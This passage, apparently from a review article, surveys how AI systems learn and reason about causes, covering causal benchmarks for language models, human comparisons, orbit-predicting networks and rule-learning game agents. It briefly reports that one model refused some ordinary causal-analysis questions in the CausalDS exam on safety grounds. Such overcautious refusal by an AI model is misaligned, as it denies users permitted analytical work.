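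Systems that learn by acting have more direct evidence about causes. A program that learns a game by trying out moves observes the results of its own interventions. The theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that it must acquire a predictive model of those results if it becomes able to pursue long enough goals. Many language models also receive rewards for their own outputs during one stage of training.

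### Learning to experiment by imitation

Lampinen and colleagues tested how much a model can learn passively from records of interventions. They built systems of five variables, A to E, each with a new causal graph. An expert program first set each variable in turn and observed what changed. The program then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and took the best action. They trained a neural network only to imitate the expert's actions.

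In the training graphs, D never affected E, even indirectly. The network then chose its own actions in graphs where the best way to raise E was to change D or a variable that affected E through D. It earned close to the highest possible reward, and its choices matched the best ones more closely than they matched those of any of four simpler strategies. Two of these strategies relied on correlations, and the other two repeated whichever earlier action had seemed to work.

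The network had therefore learned a method for finding causes, which it could apply to a causal link absent from its training. It still had to experiment on each new system, because observing the variables was not enough. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the network learned to experiment only on those five, even in combinations that had not appeared in training.

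These conditions were favourable because the expert always experimented thoroughly, the graphs were small, and the network had a separate input and action for each variable. Ordinary text rarely contains such complete records.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. In each task, one of three properties (colour, shape or texture) determined the reward, but the model wasn't told which. It could alter objects to test one property at a time, and then had to choose between objects that were each unusual in a different way. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the properties ever mattered. When the third property mattered instead, Chinchilla could still discover this, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had selected the examples for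 good performance, so the result shows that the model could extend a strategy for experimenting, but not that it would have devised one.

Explanations also helped when the rewards did not show which property mattered. In another experiment, the rewarded object differed from the rest in colour, shape and texture at once. Networks that had also learned to predict explanations about either shape or texture later chose objects by the property explained. The digit classifiers that learned to rely on colour were trained without explanations.

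Other early language models did badly on tasks of this kind. Eliza Kosoy and colleagues found that language models could not learn "overhypotheses" as people do, according to *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2023). Overhypotheses are general beliefs about how a type of system works, such as whether one blicket is enough to set off the machine or two are needed. The models Kosoy's team tested are now several generations old.

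### Reciting, inferring and discovering

In 2023 Matej Zečević, Moritz Willig and colleagues called language models "causal parrots", which talk about causality without being causal. Lampinen and colleagues describe this line of argument as saying that a language model has learned correlations between causal structures in the world and the sentences that describe them. On this view, the model can "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data", and we should not expect it to generalise.

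The argument is plausible for familiar facts. A model could learn that smoking causes cancer from the many texts that say so. But most people also learned this from others, and it is still useful causal knowledge for anyone deciding whether to smoke. Unlike a person, a parrot could not go beyond such facts, so it matters whether a test measures recall of them or the ability to reason beyond them.

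| Ability | Example | Where the causal structure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting a causal fact | Does a falling barometer cause storms? | Training data |
| Inferring with a given structure | Wib causes both zent and morv. Somebody prevents zent. Does this make morv less likely? | The prompt |
| Discovering a new structure | Here is what happened when somebody pulled each of five levers. Which ones control the light? | New data or experiments |

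Tests that have a model pick the more plausible cause of a familiar event mostly measure whether it can repeat what it learned in training. Tests that provide a causal graph and have the model work out its consequences measure inference. To measure discovery, a test has to withhold the graph and provide evidence about it, as Lampinen and colleagues did. Success with causal structures a system has not seen before is evidence of causal knowledge, whatever form that knowledge takes inside the system.

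### CLadder and Corr2Cause

Zhijing Jin and colleagues published two influential benchmarks in 2023. One of them, CLadder, has roughly 10,000 problems from all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). Each problem gives a causal graph and the relevant probabilities and asks a yes-or-no question, so the benchmark measures how well a model reasons from a causal structure it is given. The first language models did only slightly better than guessing, and the researchers concluded that such models might be far from reasoning reliably about causality.

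Most people would do badly on CLadder too. Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, note that it requires college-level statistics and pen and paper. Most participants failed even the breast cancer problem, which is simpler than many of CLadder's questions. The early failures therefore showed that the models lacked a technical skill, not that they reasoned worse than ordinary people.

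Current reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, regularly score over 90 percent on CLadder. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that these scores are weak evidence of causal reasoning. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, reached 87 percent using superficial features of the questions. Many CLadder problems state how common an outcome is with and without a treatment, then ask whether the treatment would raise it. A model can almost always find the answer by comparing those two numbers. This shortcut would give the wrong answer for the drug that looked good in the records but killed more people than it saved, but such cases seem to be rare in the benchmark.

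Clarke and colleagues also deleted the causal graph and the background conditions from the questions, and the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When the researchers deleted some or all of the probabilities, which made the answers impossible to calculate, the models still did 11 to 21 points better than guessing. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but it was almost always wrong after the researchers changed "hard-working" to "working".

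CLadder questions have been public for years and are probably in models' training data, which could raise scores considerably. When Clarke and colleagues trained four open models of very different sizes on these questions, all four improved from initial scores between 52 and 64 percent to above 94 percent after 16,000 examples.

A high CLadder score is therefore weak evidence of causal inference. But the deletions do not show that the models ignore the graph when they have it. A statistician given the question without the graph would also compare the two numbers and usually be right.

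Clarke and colleagues found that leading models scored only 49 to 52 percent on CounterBench, a separate benchmark of counterfactual questions with invented variable names. The random forest scored 79 percent on CounterBench after training only on CLadder. This suggests that high CLadder scores do not carry over to similar problems. But if half the correct answers are "yes", a model that always gave the same answer would score 50 percent. We cannot tell from the scores alone whether the models reasoned badly or misunderstood what the questions required.

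Jin and colleagues' other benchmark, Corr2Cause, tests causal discovery. Each problem states which variables correlate, both on their own and once others are known, and asks whether a proposed causal relation follows. For example, suppose that passing fronts and moist air each correlate with storms but not with each other. If there are no hidden common causes, and no influences that cancel out, fronts and moist air must both cause storms. If one caused the other through storms, or if storms caused both, fronts and moist air would correlate.

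Training can raise scores on Corr2Cause without producing a general skill. A small language model trained on more than 200,000 examples reached an F1 score of 92.0, a measure that penalises both false and missed relations. But *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) reports that models trained this way fail when the variables are renamed. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) reports that the model GLM-5.1 scored 93.2 without such training. It was used within a larger procedure, A-CBO, so the score reflects the combination rather than the model alone. On a harder version with 7 to 24 variables, the best combinations scored 81 to 82. They correctly identified common effects, like the storm in the example, 75 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for a model trained on similar problems.

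### Current models on new causal structures

Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, generate new questions to avoid testing models on familiar ones. Their program draws a causal graph at random, gives it realistic rules and probabilities, and produces a table of data. A language model then writes a story that fits the graph, and a second check compares the story with the graph. The model under test receives the story and the data and can write programs to analyse them.

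In one story, farmers receive a subsidy for irrigating their fields. The subsidy influences whether they irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. How easily water passes through the soil influences both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it. Because of this hidden common cause, nobody can work out the average effect of irrigation on erosion from the graph and the data alone, and a good analyst should say so.

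All twelve models in the study worked out the causal graph from the stories almost perfectly, but they differed in how well they recognised which questions the graph and the data could answer. The table shows some of the models' accuracy on questions that Leban and colleagues marked as either right or wrong, including those where the right response was to give no answer.

| Model | Realistic exam | Hard exam |
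|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 65% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59% | 47% |

Claude Fable 5.1 refused some questions in the realistic exam on safety grounds, which lowered its score. Leban and colleagues compiled the hard exam without stories that triggered such refusals.

The models' most common reasoning mistake was to claim that an effect could be determined from the data when it could not. Some models answered nearly every answerable question correctly but declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. They often relied on a variable like the subsidy, which affects the outcome only through the treatment. Economists also use such variables to estimate effects, but doing so requires further assumptions, such as that irrigation has the same effect on every field. The mistake therefore resembles a human expert's carelessness about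 assumptions more than ignorance of causes.

Leban and colleagues include some real causal pairs in their stories, so reciting facts might have helped the models. To check this, they changed only the story and variable names, and the results were stable. The best models' success is strong evidence that they can apply general causal rules to unfamiliar cases. It contradicts the prediction that models which learn from text cannot generalise at all.

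The exams give the model the causal relationships in the story, so they do not test whether it can discover them. A newer benchmark, CausaLab, tests discovery by letting a model intervene a limited number of times on an unknown system, then checking its predictions and its account of the mechanism.

### People and language models on the same problems

Benchmark scores do not show whether a model makes the same mistakes as people. Dettki, Lake and colleagues gave four language models the problems that 48 students had solved in an experiment by Rehder and Waldmann. In one problem, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. The students and the models judged how likely one of these three conditions was, given information about one or both of the others.

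If mobility is high, learning that urbanisation is high should make low interest in religion less likely, because urbanisation already explains the mobility. Psychologists call this explaining away. It can be measured as

P(cause 1 | effect, no cause 2) − P(cause 1 | effect, cause 2)

For a storm at low pressure in the weather model, with a front as cause 1 and moist air as cause 2, the amount of explaining away is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The students averaged only about 0.1 on their own problems. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more than the students did. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro instead treated one cause as a sign of the other, as an associative learner might.

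In 2026 Dettki, Wu and Rehder repeated the comparison in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* with more than twenty models. Most explained away much more than the students did. Most also treated the two causes as independent when the problem gave no information about the effect, whereas the students took the presence of one cause as evidence for the other. To test whether the models relied on familiar facts, the researchers replaced the variable names with random strings of characters and added irrelevant sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in much the same way throughout. Smaller models were less stable, though reasoning step by step often helped.

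A simple causal model described most of the answers well. In this model, the probability of the effect is

1 − (1 − *b*) × (1 − *m*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>*c*<sub>1</sub></sup> × (1 − *m*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>*c*<sub>2</sub></sup>

Here *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are 1 if the corresponding cause is present and 0 if not, *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the strengths of the causes, and *b* is the probability that something unmentioned produces the effect. In the barometer example, with low pressure as the only stated cause of storms, *b* is 0.1 and the strength is 7/9, which gives the same 0.8 as before. The language models' answers mostly implied strong causes and a small *b*, while the students' answers gave more weight to unmentioned causes.

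The comparison does not clearly show that the models reasoned better than the students. The problems gave no probabilities, so they have no exact right answers. They also did not say whether to ignore other possible causes, and allowing for unmentioned causes is often sensible in everyday life. The students answered with a slider that started at 50, which may have drawn their answers towards the middle. The comparison does show that recent language models do more than reproduce associations between the variables, and that they avoid some mistakes common in people.

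In *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, Dettki (2025) tested consistency by fitting the causal model to ten of the eleven types of question and predicting the answers to the eleventh. The predictions explained about 94 percent of the variation in people's answers and up to 99 percent for the most consistent language model. This consistency is a reason to credit both people and that language model with causal knowledge, although the test covered only one small graph, described in words.

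Critics see more serious weaknesses in how models answer questions about particular cases. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* (Grimaldi, 2026) argues that language models asked what would have happened to a certain patient fall back on what happens to patients in general. Grimaldi proposes testing models by rewording a question without changing its causal structure. A good reasoner should give the same answer to both versions, and a different one if the structure changes.

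That is a fair test, but many people would not pass it reliably. Small changes of wording altered students' answers about machines, although the new wording suggested a different causal structure. In counterfactual questions about hormones, some students largely ignored the particular mouse they were asked about. Comparing people with AI models would require giving both the same reworded questions. The effect of deleting the word "hard" is a clearer sign of fragility, because the word has no bearing on the causal structure.

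### Predicting orbits without the force law

Researchers can examine a model's knowledge more closely if they train it themselves on a system whose laws they know. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network with 109 million parameters on simulated planetary orbits. It learned to predict where a planet would be next, with an *R*<sup>2</sup> above 0.9999, meaning that its predictions accounted for almost all the variation in position. The researchers wanted to know whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravitation:

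force = *G* × *m*<sub>1</sub> × *m*<sub>2</sub> / *r*<sup>2</sup>

Here *G* is a constant, *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the masses of the planet and the sun, and *r* is the distance between them. Johannes Kepler had predicted orbits accurately without this law by treating them as ellipses. But the law also lets us predict the effects of interventions, such as making the sun heavier or moving the planet closer, which the ellipse alone does not allow.

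Vafa and colleagues trained the network a little further to predict forces. A network that already computed forces in order to predict orbits should learn this quickly. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the orbit alone does not determine the size of the force. The researchers therefore supplied two correct force values for each test orbit, so the network only had to account for distance. Its predictions were still poor. A program searched for a formula that matched them and found a different, meaningless one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on a single mass through a cosine of a cosine. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

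The researchers also gave three large reasoning models from 2025 a planet's positions at 450 times and the correct force values for ten of those times. They asked for the remaining values without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. All three models could presumably have recited Newton's law, so the difficulty was recognising that it applied. People also apply physical laws inconsistently, for example in problems about balance beams and falling towers. The test included no human answers to the same question, so it does not show that the models did worse than people would have.

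In a version with the board game Othello, networks that had learned to predict legal moves were trained further to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. They often got the board wrong, but their wrong boards allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. Their original training had preserved the distinctions that mattered for predicting legal moves and lost others. People made similar errors about cubes sliding down a ramp.

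*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that what a network learns about orbits depends on how it receives its data. Vafa and colleagues had represented each coordinate with one of 7,000 symbols, so the network had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring positions. It learned this only roughly, which made distances hard to work out. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the past positions during training to keep small errors from building up.

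They then varied how many past positions the network could use. Two are enough to predict the next one if the network works out the acceleration. For a short time step Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δ*t*<sup>2</sup> × acceleration

With a hundred positions, the network can instead fit an ellipse to the path and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues checked which quantities they could read from the network's internal activity with a simple formula. The table gives the approximate *R*<sup>2</sup> of the readings.

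| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

So a general-purpose network can learn to represent forces without anyone programming the law into it, but training it to predict did not encourage this. Like Kelvin's tide predictor, the network with the longer history forecast well by continuing a pattern. It relied more on the ellipse and made smaller errors, because noise affects a whole curve less than it affects two points.

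Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network could readily apply its knowledge to a new task, and a failure could mean that the knowledge was absent or merely hard to access. Liu and colleagues showed that their network contained information about forces, but this does not prove that the network used it. All their planets also orbited a sun of the same mass, so the force depended only on position, and the network never had to learn how mass affects it. An intervention, such as knocking a planet off course with a collision, would be more revealing. An ellipse fitted to the planet's old path would then give the wrong forecast, while a network that used forces would need only two positions from after the collision to predict the new path.

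### Videos of billiard balls

Models that answer questions about images and videos are harder to test for causal knowledge, because a wrong answer can come from poor vision or poor reasoning. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues showed several early models still images based on Gerstenberg's colliding balls, with arrows marking the balls' paths. GPT-4V expressed complete certainty every time that ball B would have gone through the gate if ball A had not been there. But most of the models also had trouble identifying which way the balls were moving, so their wrong counterfactual answers are weak evidence of what they had learned about causes.

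*CausalPool* (Cui, 2025) describes an experiment that tests description and counterfactual reasoning separately. A physics program generated 16,384 short videos of a single billiard ball. Descriptive questions asked what had happened, and counterfactual questions asked what would have happened if the ball had started from a different place or at a different speed. The researchers trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on one kind of question and tested them on both. Guessing would get 25 percent of the answers right.

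| Training | Descriptive questions | Counterfactual questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 27% |
| Descriptive only | 84% | 38% |
| Counterfactual only | 45% | 70% |

A counterfactual depends on what actually happened, so the researchers expected training on counterfactuals to improve the descriptions as well, but it barely did. In one example, the model correctly predicted the path of a ball whose velocity had been reversed, but wrongly reported that the actual ball had hit a wall. Cui concludes that the model had become a "blind simulator", which works out the answer from the wording of the question and ignores the video.

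If that is right, many of the questions did not test counterfactual reasoning. A question that fully specifies the ball's new position and speed is a hypothetical, and answering it requires no facts about the actual case. The model could skip abduction, the first of Pearl's three steps, and still answer correctly. Asking the same questions without the video would show how often this happened. A question about a ball that slows down on a table of unknown friction would be harder to answer without the video, because only the video shows how much friction there is.

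The model may also have still been able to detect what had happened, but learned from training on one kind of question to attend to what those questions required. Similarly, people who had learned to predict what a blicket detector would do often forgot the features that did not matter, even though they had been able to see them. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to predict the consequences of a change without learning to describe the original event, but it does not establish that larger models, or models with more varied training, would do the same.

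## World models built from explicit causal rules

Researchers have to look for indirect signs of what a trained network knows about causes, as they did with the orbit predictors. They can instead build a system that stores its general knowledge as explicit causal rules, which people can read, test and change one at a time. The strong thesis requires knowledge in this form. Researchers have mostly tried this approach on video games, where a system's mistakes do little harm and the researchers know the true rules.

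### Rules about objects in Breakout

In the game Breakout, a player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against rows of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) built a system that learns rules for such games. It starts from a list of the objects, or parts of objects, in each image, with attributes such as position and type. The researchers supplied this list, so the system did not have to learn to identify objects in images.

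Each rule, or schema, predicts one attribute or reward a moment ahead. It applies when all its conditions hold, and these can include an action by the player. If several schemas predict the same attribute, any one of them is enough:

attribute at the next step = schema 1 OR schema 2 OR … OR no change

The schemas are templates, so a rule learned from one brick applies to every brick of that type, wherever it is. The system learns schemas one at a time. Each new schema must make no false predictions about the recorded data and account for events that earlier schemas do not. Finding the best possible set is NP-hard, meaning no known method can do it quickly for large problems, so the system uses a good set that may not be the best.

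To plan, the system first works forward to find rewards that look reachable. It then assumes that the earliest one occurs and searches backwards through the schemas for actions that would lead to it. The result includes an imagined scenario that gives the position of every object at each step.

The researchers trained the system on a small version of Breakout and tested it on altered versions without further training. For comparison, they trained a neural network called A3C on the standard version. The table shows average scores.

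| Altered game | Schema Network | A3C |
|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 41.4 | 11.1 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 35.2 | 8.0 |
| Bricks that reappear in random places | 21.4 | 6.9 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −0.1 | −17.5 |

A3C had twice as many training images and the same information about objects. Its scores are averages of its two best training runs out of five. In another test, bricks of some colours gave a point and others took one away. Both systems trained with the colours randomly mixed. When the researchers then put all the good bricks on one side, the Schema Network aimed for that side and A3C showed no preference.

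These results show that the rules transferred to new layouts, but not that a system needs separate rules for such transfer. A3C learns which action to take and does not predict what will happen next, so it had no model for planning a route around a new wall. A fairer comparison would be with a network that learns to predict the game and plans with its predictions. The games were also deterministic, and the system had perfect information about the objects.

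### Learning new games as fast as people

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) compares a rule-learning system called EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple video games. EMPA learns three kinds of rule: how each type of object moves by itself, what happens when two types touch, and what wins or loses the game. A game with ten types of object has more than 3.6 × 10<sup>37</sup> possible sets of rules. EMPA starts by treating them all as equally likely, then favours those that best predict what happens in the game.

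EMPA also runs experiments. If it has never observed two types of object touching, it may plan a long series of moves solely to observe what happens when they do. Otherwise it uses the most probable rules to simulate the results of different moves and chooses a promising sequence.

The researchers drew every object as a plain coloured block, so that nobody could recognise a key or a monster. They measured learning efficiency as

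(levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

A player who wins all five levels of a game in 500 steps has an efficiency score of 0.01. EMPA's efficiency was between a tenth of people's and ten times people's on 79 of the 90 games, and it was more efficient than people on roughly two-thirds. DDQN, a neural network that learns by trial and error, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games. In one game, people and EMPA could avoid fast-moving creatures, fetch a key and reach the exit on every level within 500 steps. DDQN took 100,000 steps to win four levels and had not won the fifth after a million steps.

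Explicit rules were only part of EMPA's advantage. When the researchers replaced its planned experiments with random moves, or removed parts of its planner, it failed about as many games as DDQN. EMPA also expressed its rules in the same language the games were written in, so the rules it could consider always included a correct description of the game. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that the approach might not work as well in environments that fit its assumptions less closely.

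### Rules written as programs

A general-purpose programming language can express many more kinds of rule, but it also allows far more wrong ones. Language models make the search practical because they can propose plausible programs and correct them. Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, describe an agent that works as follows:

1. It tries some actions and records what happens.
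2. A language model reads some of the records and writes a Python program that predicts the next state and the reward.
3. The agent tests the program on all the records. If any prediction is wrong, the language model receives the failures and revises the program.
4. The agent uses the program to plan its next actions, and returns to step 3 if something unexpected happens.

The program must also be optimistic, meaning that it must imply that the goal is reachable. An agent that has to open a door with a key, but has never received a reward, might adopt a program in which touching the key gives a reward. That rule is probably false, but it leads the agent to fetch the key.

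Tang and colleagues prove that such an agent needs at most *D* × (*K* + 1) actions to reach its goal. *D* is the largest number of steps between any two states, and *K* is the size of the largest set of observations in which none follows from the others. If *D* is 20 and *K* is 9, the limit is 200 actions. The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic and that the agent can express the environment's true rules, plan perfectly, and always find a program that meets both requirements.

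The researchers tested WorldCoder on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. After 50 actions, it had a program that also worked on levels with more boxes. Networks trained by trial and error, including some that learn a predictive model, needed over a million steps to learn to solve levels with two boxes. The Breakout study lacked such a comparison, but this one was unequal because WorldCoder's language model, GPT-4, already knew about Sokoban. That knowledge was not enough by itself, since a language model that chose its moves directly solved only 15 percent of basic levels. WorldCoder also learned a version with an unfamiliar rule, in which teleporters stopped working whenever a box blocked them.

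A single program becomes hard to write and correct as a game gets more complicated. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, therefore use hundreds of small programs, each for one causal law, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". Each program *i* gives a probability P<sub>i</sub> to every possible next value of an object's attribute. The system combines them using weights *w*<sub>i</sub>, which it fits to the records:

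P(next value) is proportional to the product of P<sub>i</sub>(next value)<sup>*w*<sub>i</sub></sup> over all the programs

Suppose one program, with weight 1, gives a 90 percent probability that pressing "left" moves the player left, and another, with weight 3, gives a 90 percent probability that a player next to a wall stays put. At a wall, moving scores 0.9 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> = 0.0009 and staying scores 0.1 × 0.9<sup>3</sup> = 0.0729, so the player stays with probability 0.99. Away from walls, the second program treats all outcomes as equally likely, so it has no effect. The system can therefore add or remove the rule about walls without rewriting the rule about movement.

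In the difficult game Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World learned from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames in which the player never scored, followed by at most 3,000 steps of its own. Its model had more than 4,000 lines of code. WorldCoder's model of the same game had fewer than 100 lines and wrongly let the player fly. Plans made with PoE-World reached the first key in 5 of 9 attempts, and in 4 of 9 when the researchers rearranged the game. A neural network trained for 20 million steps never reached the key.

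PoE-World did less well at Pong, losing by 12 points on average, while the network won by 17 after its 20 million steps. When the researchers added two more balls and two more opponents, the network won by only about 1 point, while PoE-World lost by 14, slightly more than before. PoE-World also depended on a separate object-detection program, which the researchers had to repair by hand for each game.

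### Results from 2026

Agents based on recent language models can work out the rules of unfamiliar games and write them down as programs. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that organises this work and reports tests of it on the 25 public games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Players see a coloured grid and have up to seven actions, but nobody tells them what the actions do or how to win. The score combines the levels completed with the number of actions used, and 100 percent matches the performance of people playing for the first time.

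Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7 percent with its usual coding tools and 99.2 percent with Schema. The usual tools also let the model take notes and run code, so the gain came from how Schema organises the work. Zeng and colleagues removed or replaced one component at a time, using the weaker model Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 72.9% |
| Rules in ordinary prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
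| No tool for testing the program against past observations | 62.3% |
| No automatic search for plans | 59.2% |
| No check of each prediction while acting | 52.4% |

The last component stops a plan as soon as something unexpected happens. In one game, an agent without this component assumed it could refuel at the same station more than once. It continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, went back to a used station and ran out of energy.

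Replacing the program with prose lowered performance by 14 points. Prose can express the same causal rules, so the drop measures the value of rules that a computer can run, not the value of causal rules in general.

Zeng and colleagues also used DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra won all 21 public games with Schema and 19 without it. At medium effort, it won 19 games and lost 34 lives with Schema, compared with 11 wins and 96 lives lost without it.

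The advantage on ARC-AGI-3 has since narrowed. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) compares agents that reason directly with agents that build and repair programs. In its latest results, every condition averages at least 98.68 percent on the public games. The GPT-6.2 models still use fewer actions with programs. Claude models do not build a program unless prompted, but they use fewer actions when the software automatically starts a repair after a wrong prediction. For the newest models, an explicit program therefore reduces the number of actions in these games but is hardly necessary for a high score.

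Programs can be exact when the rules are known in advance. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), programs written from symbolic descriptions of three environments made no errors in 24 simulations of 20 steps each. Any errors would have to come from the description or from how the system perceives its surroundings.

### Planning without causal variables

Learned simulators such as Dreamer also plan by imagining what will happen, but they have no explicit rules about objects. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, explains how such a system produces an imagined rollout:

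1. A network called the encoder compresses the latest observation into a list of numbers, the latent state, with the help of a memory of earlier events.
2. The system chooses an action.
3. A second network updates the memory using the latent state and the action.
4. A third network uses the memory to predict probabilities for the next latent state, and the system draws one at random.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 for as long as it wants to look ahead.

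Another network can turn latent states back into images, but rollouts don't need these images. The system can compare rollouts to learn which actions lead to rewards without trying them in the real environment. According to the survey *World Models*, the Dreamer systems learned complex behaviour entirely in such rollouts. The survey also describes MuZero, which surpassed people in several difficult domains without being given the rules. MuZero's model predicts only what is needed for planning.

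These simulators fit the weak thesis because they learn what follows from their own actions. But Kori and Russo note that the numbers in Dreamer's latent state need not correspond to anything a person would recognise as a cause. Someone who wanted to move the paddle in an imagined game of Breakout might find no single number to change, whereas a Schema Network has a separate variable for the paddle's position.

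Learned simulators can also break rules that hold everywhere in a game. Piriyakulkij and colleagues point out that one such simulator, Diamond, still generated scenes of players walking through walls after training on almost 100 hours of play. Small errors also build up in long rollouts. If each step has a 1 percent chance of a serious mistake, only about 37 percent of 100-step rollouts will have none. An explicit program is exact if its rules are right, but a wrong rule can ruin every rollout in which it applies.

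The main advantage of learned simulators is that they work directly from images. Schema Networks, EMPA and PoE-World all need a list of objects before they can learn any rules.

### Recovering variables from images

Causal representation learning is the attempt to recover causal variables from raw input such as images. Kori and Russo use the example of a robot that sees a red block and a blue block on a table. Causal rules need variables such as the position of each block, not the colour of each pixel.

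Images alone do not determine these variables. Suppose the blocks lie along a line, and their positions vary independently according to the same bell curve. The midpoint between the blocks and the gap between them then also vary independently, so a network could reproduce the images equally well using either the two positions or the midpoint and the gap. The same problem arises with other distributions if the network can use any smooth function, because it can first stretch other independent variables into bell curves and then mix them in the same way.

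Stronger assumptions can narrow the choice. Kori and Russo cite a proof that if the variables follow a suitable mixture of distributions, images determine them up to a linear transformation. That still allows the midpoint and the gap, but it rules out nonlinear combinations of the variables. Under even stronger assumptions, only the order, scale and zero point of the variables remain undetermined. This remaining ambiguity is usually harmless, like measuring in inches instead of centimetres.

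Interventions can also undo a linear mixture. Suppose the robot has learned to represent the blocks by their midpoint and the gap between them, and the red block is at 3 and the blue one at 5. Pushing the red block to 4 moves the midpoint from 4 to 4.5 and shrinks the gap from 2 to 1. Every push on the red block changes the two numbers in this ratio, while a push on the blue block that raises the midpoint by 0.5 widens the gap by 1. The robot can define one new variable for each pattern of change, and these will be the two blocks' positions, apart from scale and zero point. But it has to assume that each push directly affects only one variable.

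Once the system has the right variables, it still has to learn which affect which. Its observations may fit more than one causal graph, as those in the barometer diary did.

The 2026 literature on these models contains more theory than working systems. Kori and Russo collect proofs about separate parts of the task, such as recovering objects or their attributes, each with its own assumptions. They add a definition of a causal world model and state how its parts must fit together, assuming no hidden common causes. They report practical benefits mainly where researchers already have the variables, in which case methods that learn which few variables affect each other can generalise better.

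Yu and Inamura (2026), in *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence*, find that most work on causal representation learning uses passive observation and rarely involves interventions. They propose a conceptual framework for a robot that would experiment and keep revising its own causal graph, but they have not tested such a robot. The opinion paper *How Can Causal AI Benefit World Models?* calls the move from correlation to causality a necessary leap for agents that understand the world. Dreamer and MuZero show that agents can perform very well without explicit causal variables, at least in the environments they trained in.

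### Variables and levels of detail

Even a perfect method for recovering variables would not determine which ones a system should use. If the robot pushed both blocks at once with a wide bar, their midpoint and the gap between them would be more useful than their two positions. Kansky and colleagues suggest that surfaces may be the best units for predicting collisions, while whole objects may be better for predicting what a player can control.

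A reasonable solution is to use the least detailed variables that still predict the effects of the actions under consideration, as people do with toilet handles. A system can also add variables when it needs them. *OPINE-World* (2026), another program-writing agent for ARC-AGI-3, constructs new relations between objects to represent the conditions in which a rule applies. But one description can cover several different interventions. "Bring the blocks closer together" could mean pushing either block, and perhaps only one of those pushes would knock over a cup. The system would then need the blocks' separate positions.

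### Exceptions and feedback

Almost every rule about the real world has exceptions, and nobody can list them all. Artificial intelligence researchers call this the qualification problem. A grill lights when someone turns on the gas and presses the igniter, unless the igniter is wet, the wind is too strong or an insect has built a nest in the gas pipe.

One response is to combine the exceptions into a single probability of failure, as in the earlier model of the grill. That probability is enough for a forecast but does not help find out why the grill failed today. PoE-World can add an exception as a separate program with a higher weight, and Schema stops to re-evaluate when a prediction fails. EMPA assumes that the same contact always has the same effect. Tsividis and colleagues defend this assumption as a shortcut that people also use, and suggest extending the system to learn rules that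 hold only some of the time.

The best reply is therefore that a system doesn't need a complete list of exceptions if it can notice them and revise its rules. This works well in games, where losing does little harm, but less well when failures are dangerous. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* points out that the most important events in physical systems may never appear in the training data, which is also a problem for learned simulators.

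Feedback loops are easier to handle, because a causal model can avoid the loop by using separate variables for each moment. For example, a cold room makes a thermostat switch on the heating, and the heating warms the room. In the model, the current temperature affects whether the heating is on, which affects the temperature a minute later. Game models already do this, because their rules predict each step from the one before.

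The solution depends on observing the system often enough. If someone recorded only daily averages, the average might be 20 degrees every day, however much the heating ran, and heating would seem to have no effect on temperature. Switching off the thermostat for a day would correct this mistake.

### Domains without clean mechanisms

Nearly all the successes described here come from games, and a computer game is itself a program, so a fairly short set of exact rules must exist. The same is true of other software. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a system that represents websites as a fixed set of states with definite transitions. But there may be no comparable set of rules for a conversation, a market or a crumpled shirt.

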